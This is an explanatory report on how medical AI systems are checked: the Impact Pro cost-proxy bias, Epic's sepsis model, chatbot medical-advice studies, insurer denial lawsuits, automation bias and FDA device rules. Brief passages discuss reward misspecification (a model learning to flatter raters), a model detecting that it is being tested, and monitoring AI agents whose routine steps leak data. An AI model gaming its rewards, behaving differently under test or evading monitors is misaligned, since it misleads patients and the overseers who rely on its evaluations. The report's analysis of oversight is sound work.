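Limits on orders and payments can stop a system that does something extreme, but they are little use against software that gives thousands of patients slightly wrong scores, because each score looks ordinary. Outside researchers found serious faults in two hospital systems of this kind by comparing their scores with medical records. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews some medical software before companies may sell it, did not make either discovery.

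### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used products. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group.

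The software scored each patient from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients in the top 3 per cent for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The software was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, but its users treated the score as a measure of who needed care.

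Cost is an imperfect proxy for illness, meaning a stand-in for something harder to measure. Sicker people usually need more treatment, but cost also depends on how easily they can get it. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs her insurer $9,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic, can't easily take time off work, and costs $7,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will give the second patient a lower score, although she is just as ill.

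Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern by race. They had scores, claims and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Yet the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. Black patients were sicker at the same score because they cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other possible causes, such as transport, the demands of work, distrust of the health system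 and the way doctors treated Black patients.

To estimate the size of the bias, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients nearest the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the score was supposed to predict, which no hospital knows in advance, so 46.5 per cent is better read as a measure of the bias than as a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

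The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. They tested the models on patients excluded from the training, with the following results for the top 3 per cent of scores.

| Model trained to predict | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
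| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but that matters only if the aim is to find them.

Doctors who saw the scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the most predicted illnesses at each score.

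The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis, and the manufacturer confirmed the result by repeating the work on 3,695,943 of its own patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Together they then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to put improvements into a later version.

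On 25 October 2019, New York's health commissioner and its Department of Financial Services, which investigated the Apple Card soon afterwards, wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune, UnitedHealth replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

That defence was accurate, which is a problem for the banks' approach to checking models, because the model would have passed a back-test against actual costs. An industry review of ten such products had also judged them by how well they predicted cost. A validator would have been more likely to find the fault in the earlier review of conceptual soundness, by asking why the developers chose to predict cost.

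### The sepsis warning

The second system's predictions were often wrong, which is a more familiar weakness. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days, and prompt treatment saves lives. The model calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

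In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the scores Epic's model gave 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

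At the threshold Michigan used, the model had a sensitivity of 33 per cent (the share of sepsis cases it flagged) and a specificity of 83 per cent (the share of other patients it correctly left alone). For 1,000 hospital stays, this gives:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts are right, or about one in eight. Staff would have to check all 181 patients, and the model would still miss two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors had also spotted many of the patients it flagged. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

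The share of correct alerts depends on the hospital as well as the model. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *t* and a proportion *p* of patients who develop sepsis, it is

*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)].

If only 2 per cent of patients developed sepsis, about one alert in 26 would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. A hospital therefore can't assume that its share of correct alerts will match another hospital's, even if the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.

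Epic objected that the study had left out tuning that should come before real use, and that Michigan's threshold was relatively low and suited a team that wanted to flag many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see its formula.

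The two sides were partly measuring different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the study's authors accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but thought its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, was imprecise and of little clinical use. Part of the problem was again a label chosen for convenience.

The model's inputs were also a problem because they included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. A score that rises after such an order may be a correct prediction, but it gives the doctor no new information. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance in a later Michigan study that used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment.

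Results also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model's first version. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Reliable warnings would be especially valuable for these patients.

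### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. The original had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. The new model also stayed useful when the researchers counted only the scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests.

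This time the developer's figures held up, which shows that a company's own tests can be reliable. Hospitals still needed local checks, because to catch 60 per cent of cases, one site had to set its threshold at 14 and another at 37. At Michigan, the new model caught 60 per cent of cases with a specificity of 83 per cent. Its predecessor caught 33 per cent at the same specificity in 2021, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. Only about one of the new model's alerts in eight was still right, because sepsis was rarer among the visits in the newer study. Across the four sites, staff would have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours.

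The favourable AUCs also exclude some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the hospital has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out people who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study could count only patients whom doctors eventually treated for a suspected infection, and it did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

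According to Fierce Healthcare, an editorial published with the 2021 study warned that more complex models might create "insurmountable barriers" to local checking. The second version is more complex than the first, but four health systems still checked it. They did not need to understand its calculations, because they had its scores and records of who developed sepsis.

### Finding a wrong target in a general model

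One company trained its model to predict cost, although its customers wanted to find illness. The same kind of mistake can occur with a language model. Computer scientists call this problem reward misspecification, which means that a system learns from a signal, such as a label or a rating, that differs from what its designers want. Chen, Benton and colleagues deliberately created an extreme case by rewarding a model for following hints to wrong answers.

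An accidental case could be much harder to notice. Developers often train language models further on people's ratings of the models' answers. If raters like answers that sound reassuring, a model might learn to reassure people with chest pain, and its average rating would go up. Checking it against more ratings from similar people would miss the problem, just as checking Impact Pro against costs did.

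Obermeyer and colleagues avoided this circularity because the hospital had health records that did not depend on cost. A developer could similarly check a model's answers about chest pain by asking doctors to review them, or by following patients to see who had a heart attack. But the same ratings also affect how the model drafts contracts and comforts bereaved people, and no single record shows whether it does all of these well, so each use needs its own check. Correcting the ratings for one use may also make the model worse at another, whereas a health-needs score has only one use.

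Health has no single measure either, so the contrast is not as sharp as it seems. A count of chronic illnesses gives mild arthritis the same weight as heart failure, and it can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor. The researchers therefore used several measures, including blood tests, which all agreed. Evaluators of a general model can also combine imperfect measures, but they need many more and have less reason to expect them to agree.

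The question that exposed the fault is easier to apply to other kinds of AI. A regulator can require any developer to state what its model's training rewards and to compare this with at least one outcome not used in training. For a general model, the answer would cover only the uses the developer had examined, but it would still be more informative than another average rating.

### Exam scores and real users

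Epic's tests and Michigan's tests both measured how well a score predicted sepsis, though in different hospitals and with different definitions. The gap between test and use can be wider for medical language models, because they are usually tested on exams but used by worried people who don't know which symptoms to mention.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to an ambulance. Other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly an internet search.

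When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in only 66 to 73 per cent. Participants who used the models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their final answers, less often than the group without a chatbot, and were no better than that group at choosing where to seek care.

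Transcripts show how the information got lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out details the model needed. The models offered 2.21 possible conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and people were poor at picking the right one. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

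Scores on exam questions about the same conditions did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the scenario right. Testing with simulated patients, played by another language model, was not much better. The simulated patients did better than real people on average, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to the human participants' success.

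The study is limited because it used models from 2024 and participants who were imagining their symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave out more. Newer models may be better at asking questions, although the researchers consider it unclear whether higher exam scores will help real users. The finding is therefore more useful for deciding how to test a chatbot than for judging how good today's chatbots are.

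In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors judged 888 answers from four chatbots to questions a patient might ask. Depending on the chatbot, they rated 21.6 to 43.2 per cent of answers as problematic and 5 to 13 per cent as unsafe. These models are now out of date, and the study did not measure what patients did after reading the answers. In the simulated psychiatric interviews of *MentalHospital* (2026), medical trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points on objective measures of competence, though the best language models matched or beat experts in ratings of expressed empathy and choice of treatment. Given Bean and colleagues' experience with simulated patients, neither result is a safe guide to a real clinic.

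Exam scores may also be inflated if a model saw the questions during training. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, designed a check for this using 3,076 medical questions and fourteen current models. In one test they withhold the answer choices. In another they show only the choices and ask the model to reconstruct the question. A model that can reconstruct it has probably memorised the item. Even an uncontaminated exam would not test a model on real patients. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) proposes a better way to score medical benchmarks, but still recommends validating models in the workplace before they are used there.

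That advice is practical when a hospital gives a language model a defined job. If the model reads nurses' notes and flags possible sepsis, the hospital can log its alerts and compare them with diagnoses, as Michigan did. The outcomes are in the hospital's own records, so it doesn't need the developer's permission to see them.

With a public chatbot, the evidence is split between the developer, which has the conversation but rarely learns the diagnosis, and the hospital, which has only the diagnosis. An outside researcher usually has neither. Linking a conversation to a diagnosis would require the patient's consent and the developer's cooperation.

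A randomised test with volunteers avoids this problem because doctors settle the right answers in advance. Regulators could ask for such tests before a developer promotes a chatbot for medical advice, although a capable model might detect that it was being tested, which a sepsis score cannot do. Keeping the results current is a harder problem. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, when newer models had already overtaken all three they tested. Their ten scenarios also covered one kind of medical advice in one country, and people ask the same chatbots about drug doses, their children's fevers and their debts.

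## Human review of insurance denials

When nobody can be sure that a system's output is right, an obvious safeguard is to have a qualified person check it before it takes effect. Many US states expect a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, even if the insurer uses software to pick out doubtful claims. In lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest insurers, patients allege that the doctors' reviews were a formality.

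### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna had listed the conditions for which it would pay for certain tests and treatments. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors then rejected them in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Reviewing each claim for five minutes would have taken about 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months.

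One patient, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for it, and when he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Few patients reach outside review, and Cigna itself estimated that only 5 per cent would appeal a PxDx denial.

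Cost explains why the reviews were so short. According to former executives, ordinary processing of a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims unexamined. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. Staff expected this to produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing them all would have cost about $3.6 million. On these figures, a rule requiring proper reviews would have led Cigna to pay the claims, because the reviews would have cost more than the denials saved.

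Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. It has also defended PxDx as an industry-standard review, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. In its formal answer to the California suit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is certainly much simpler than a language model, but the label matters little because the complaint is about what the doctors did with the software's output.

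No court has decided the disputed facts. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the California suit continue. Cigna's plan documents promised that a medical director would make decisions about medical necessity, and Drozd did not accept that pushing a button was enough. He wrote that this reading "conflicts with the plain language of the plan", Courthouse News reported. But he was deciding only whether the plaintiffs had a case to argue, so he had to take their account as true. He dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked him to let them represent 3 million members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Under the timetable both sides proposed in Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend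 Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. Another group of patients is suing over PxDx in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

The UnitedHealth case concerns a prediction tool called nH Predict. The tool belongs to the company's subsidiary naviHealth, which manages rehabilitation after hospital stays for members of Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's traditional Medicare insurance. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

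Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after a few weeks, although his physical therapist's notes described paralysed and weak muscles. According to the complaint, as summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, he stayed for another year until he died, at a cost of about $150,000. His estate and the other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that allows a difference of less than five hours. If the target applied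 to an average over many patients, staff could have departed further from the prediction in a single case, but giving one patient an extra week would have meant sending others home early.

UnitedHealth's reply is more detailed than Cigna's. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. When a coordinator cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians. The company says these physicians examine each patient's clinical information and do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and help choose the date of the next review.

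Even on this account, the tool can affect who loses coverage. Suppose a patient will need daily nursing for 18 days. If the prediction leads the coordinator to schedule a review on day 14, a physician may have to judge a borderline case. If the review falls on day 21, the patient no longer needs daily nursing, so there is nothing to dispute. The prediction would determine which patients had their coverage questioned, and when, even if the physician read every file carefully and never saw the prediction.

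The courts have also not settled the main question of whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to decide coverage. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims, but he let two contract claims proceed because the plan documents promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins left the main question open. She ordered the company to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, the incentives of the staff who use it and the work of the company's AI Review Board, but not the source code or data. In this dispute, evidence about how people used the tool is more useful than its formula.

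Elkins also cited a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is suggestive, but the company took on naviHealth's staff and tool at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone. In September 2026 UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. These dates may slip, since she later extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose other changes.

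The often-repeated 90 per cent error rate that plaintiffs attribute to nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reports the plaintiffs' estimate that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that means 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The figure leaves out patients who never appealed, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A random sample avoids this problem. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of a sample of prior-authorisation denials by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers, and found that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The review covered many insurers and kinds of care, so its result is not an error rate for nH Predict, but it suggests how much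 a reversal rate can differ from the share of all denials that are wrong.

### Automation bias

An insurer's doctors may agree too readily with the software even if the insurer gives them enough time and never punishes disagreement. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7 per cent of the time and very experienced ones 82.3 per cent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8 and 45.5 per cent. Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced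 group still got more than half of these scans wrong. Some of the scans might have been hard to rate even without a suggestion, so automation bias may not explain the whole drop.

Showing people why software reached its conclusion may do little to help them catch its mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), in which 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A reasonably good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Some clinicians were also shown which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model. For the biased model, these areas could be irrelevant to the diagnosis. Seeing these explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, a difference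 that could have been due to chance.

So the information reviewers need is mainly evidence about the patient that doesn't come from the software. It may also help to have reviewers write down their own view before they see the software's suggestion, though this takes longer and gives up some of the saving that made the software attractive. Reviewers also need authority: disagreeing with the software must actually change the decision, and they must not lose their bonus or job for it. According to the two lawsuits, Cigna's doctors had neither the time nor the file, while naviHealth's staff had the file but weren't free to act on it.

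### Rules that require a person

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including the medical history and the treating doctor's recommendations. A physician or other suitable professional must review a denial. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare explained in guidance that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end coverage because of the prediction alone and must check whether the patient still needs the care. That situation is very close to the dispute over nH Predict, although Lokken's denial came before the rule.

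California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that the state regulates. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves those decisions for a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing that a simple matching list isn't AI.

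The federal government is also bringing AI into traditional Medicare, which has rarely required approval in advance. In its WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, technology companies use AI to help screen requests for certain procedures that the government considers prone to waste, such as some skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request. But the clinicians work for companies that gain from refusals, because the companies earn a share of the spending they avert. The agency that runs Medicare says it will also judge the companies on quality. Whether this is enough to offset the incentive to refuse depends on how carefully the agency audits refusals.

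All three arrangements specify who must decide, but none sets a minimum time for each case. An insurer could employ qualified doctors, show them the right records and still assign them so many cases that they can finish only by agreeing with the software. Regulators could ask for the average time per denial, which would have exposed Cigna's 1.2 seconds. They could also ask how often reviewers disagree with the software. A rate of zero over thousands of cases would be suspicious, but requiring a certain rate would only encourage reviewers to disagree at random. A better test would be to slip cases with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, much as airports test their screeners with images of fake weapons.

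That test and the requirements of time, independent information and authority would work for any system that gives a person decisions to review, including a language model that drafts denials. The insurance rules carry over to this use almost unchanged.

### When the system takes thousands of steps

Now suppose an insurer gives the whole job to an AI agent. The agent requests records, asks nursing homes for missing notes, compares each case with the coverage rules, drafts a decision and schedules the next review. If it handles 1,000 cases a day and takes 200 steps on each, reviewing every step for 30 seconds would take about 1,670 hours a day. The insurer would need more than 200 full-time reviewers for one agent, and each would see only fragments of its work.

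Human review can be manageable if people check only the consequential actions. If the agent proposes 150 denials a day, spending five minutes on each takes 12.5 hours, which two clinicians can manage. SB 1120 already works roughly like this, because it lets software do much of the preparation but reserves denials for a professional. This approach works well where harmful actions are few and easy to recognise. But the clinician sees a file that the agent assembled, so if the agent never requested the therapist's notes, even a careful reviewer may approve a bad denial. The scheduling problem at UnitedHealth would also remain, because choosing a review date looks like a clerical step and so would not be sent for review.

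The list of consequential actions is much harder to write for an agent with an open-ended task. Deleting a database or paying a large bill clearly belongs on it. But an agent might read a patient's file, summarise it and send the summary to a supplier who has no right to see it. Reading files, summarising them and writing to suppliers are all routine, so a reviewer might have no reason to stop any single step.

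Another option is to review a random sample, as the inspector general did with denials. Reviewers should then sample complete tasks, since the harm in the last example is visible only when the steps are seen together. Sampling gives reviewers time to examine each task thoroughly, but it can miss rare, serious errors, as with the bank's disputes agent. An insurer that finds a pattern of wrong denials can reopen old cases and pay the bills, though the money may come too late for a patient who went home without care.

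Because software can check every step, developers also use a second model to monitor an agent's actions and alert a person to suspicious ones. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 steps a day and 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of harmful steps and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will produce about 1,010 alerts, of which nine or ten are real. At five minutes per alert, staff would need 84 hours to review each day's alerts. An understaffed team that knows 99 alerts in 100 are false may start going through them as fast as Cigna's doctors allegedly went through claims. The insurer could have the monitor block the most suspicious steps automatically and send people only the uncertain ones, but then no person would judge the other steps. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots.

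None of these methods helps much when the reviewer can't judge the work. A nurse can tell from a good record whether a patient still needs daily care, but an extra hour wouldn't help that nurse check the agent's rewrite of the insurer's payment software or its new statistical method for setting premiums. The insurer can bring in a specialist if one exists who can follow the work at a reasonable cost. It can also give the reviewer a second AI system to explain the agent's work, but the reviewer may defer to that system for the same reasons that radiologists deferred to AI. If nobody available can check the work, the insurer must narrow the agent's task or rely on controls that need no human judgement, such as the hard limits used in trading.

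## Medical device approval and the problem of intended use

A system with a narrow task is easier to check, and American medical device law pushes companies to define the task before they sell the product. The FDA judges a device by its intended use, the purpose its maker claims for it. Examiners therefore have something definite to test, but the developer of a general chatbot also has a reason to claim no medical purpose.

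### Claims, classes and routes to market

A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body without acting as a drug. An app that encourages people to walk more is not a device, but the same app could become one if the company sold it as a treatment for heart failure. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its outside advisers, explains that the agency looks for a company's "objective intent". Evidence of that intent can include the company's statements, the product's design or how the company distributes it, so a product with a disclaimer may still be a device.

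The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most of those in class I, the lowest, can go on sale without a review. The maker of a riskier device usually takes one of three routes:

- 510(k) clearance, for low to moderate risk. The maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate.
- De Novo classification, for low to moderate risk when no predicate exists.
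- Premarket approval, for high risk. The maker must show that the device is safe and effective on its own evidence.

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. Most had come through 510(k).

### One device from claim to label

UpDoc is software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A doctor enters a plan that sets the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, blood glucose target and rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings to an app by typing or talking, and the app calculates the next dose from the plan. The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc in December 2025 as a class II device.

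The predicate was an older insulin program called d-Nav. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the two products had the same intended use, kinds of users and settings, and differed mainly in the insulins they supported. The agency classified UpDoc under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function, which suggests that its categories are flexible.

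The "Clinical Studies" section of the summary contains only the words "Not applicable". The company showed, in tests with representative patients and clinicians, that people could use the software without dangerous mistakes. It also submitted documents on the software's design, testing, hazards and security. But it did not have to show that UpDoc's users controlled their diabetes better than other patients. This is defensible if d-Nav works and UpDoc does the same job, since a doctor sets the dosing rule anyway.

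The label limits UpDoc to prescription use and warns against using it for type 1 diabetes. Because the claim is so specific, a tester knows to check whether the dose is right for a given plan and set of readings.

### Whether the FDA has authorised a language model

In June 2026 UpDoc (2026) announced that its product was the first FDA-cleared software device to use language models that talk to patients. Yet in September a spokeswoman for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any device enabled by generative AI.

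Both statements may be true. The FDA counts a device as "GenAI-enabled" only if generative AI is integral to its output or functionality, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The decision summary for UpDoc mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, infers from the summary and a patent that a language model handles the conversation and passes the data to a fixed dosing procedure. The summary is consistent with this reading, because it requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

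By late 2026 the FDA had cleared a device that contains a language model, if its maker's account is right, but the clearance did not let the model choose the dose. Two products that would give generative AI a larger role, drafting chest X-ray reports for radiologists, received "breakthrough" designations in 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this status helps a company work with the agency but does not permit it to sell the product.

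UpDoc appears to be designed like the bank's system that uses a language model to read payslips and a scorecard to make the decision. The old test still works for the dosing formula, but the conversation needs its own test. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the model records 150, the formula will produce the wrong dose even though it is working correctly.

### Changes agreed in advance

A company that significantly changes a device normally has to go back to the FDA for authorisation. It can avoid this for changes it already expects to make by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the company will test them and what limits it will respect. The FDA authorises the plan along with the device.

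UpDoc's plan allows six kinds of change, including adding new insulins, raising the maximum dose a doctor can set, translating the app into Spanish and importing readings from other software. Each new version must pass every automated test, and imported readings must exactly match those a patient enters by hand. No change may alter the core dosing decisions.

This works because UpDoc could list its changes and say what a correct result would be. The maker of a device built on a language model may be unable to do either. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that another company often supplies the model and may update it after the device is on sale. The device maker cannot describe a change that its supplier hasn't planned yet. It could keep using the old version, but only as long as the supplier is willing to run it.

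A plan could instead specify the test a new version must pass, without specifying what will change. For example, the FDA might accept any new version that does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of 1,000 conversations. Suppose the old version gave unsafe advice in 20 of them and the new one gives unsafe advice in 20 different ones. The scores are the same, but all the new errors might involve pregnant women. Comparing the answers one by one would reveal this, and then somebody would have to decide which set of errors was worse. UpDoc's plan doesn't require that judgement, because its tests have exact answers and it allows no failures.

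The FDA told its advisers in 2025 that change plans might be particularly useful for generative AI. It said it would look at limits on automatic updates, performance monitoring, and the warnings users receive if a device departs from its plan. These checks are sensible, but they depend on somebody noticing the departure.

### Harm after sale

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Doctors and patients may report problems but don't have to.

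Reporting works best for visible failures. Nurses notice when an infusion pump stops. But if software misses an early cancer on a scan, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later, and perhaps nobody will connect the delay with the software. Similarly, Epic's first sepsis model gave no outward sign that it was missing most cases. The American Hospital Association has urged the FDA to improve how its reporting system captures problems such as unstable algorithms and patients who differ from those in the training data, according to 24x7's *AHA urges FDA adopt risk based oversight AI enabled medical devices*. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes.

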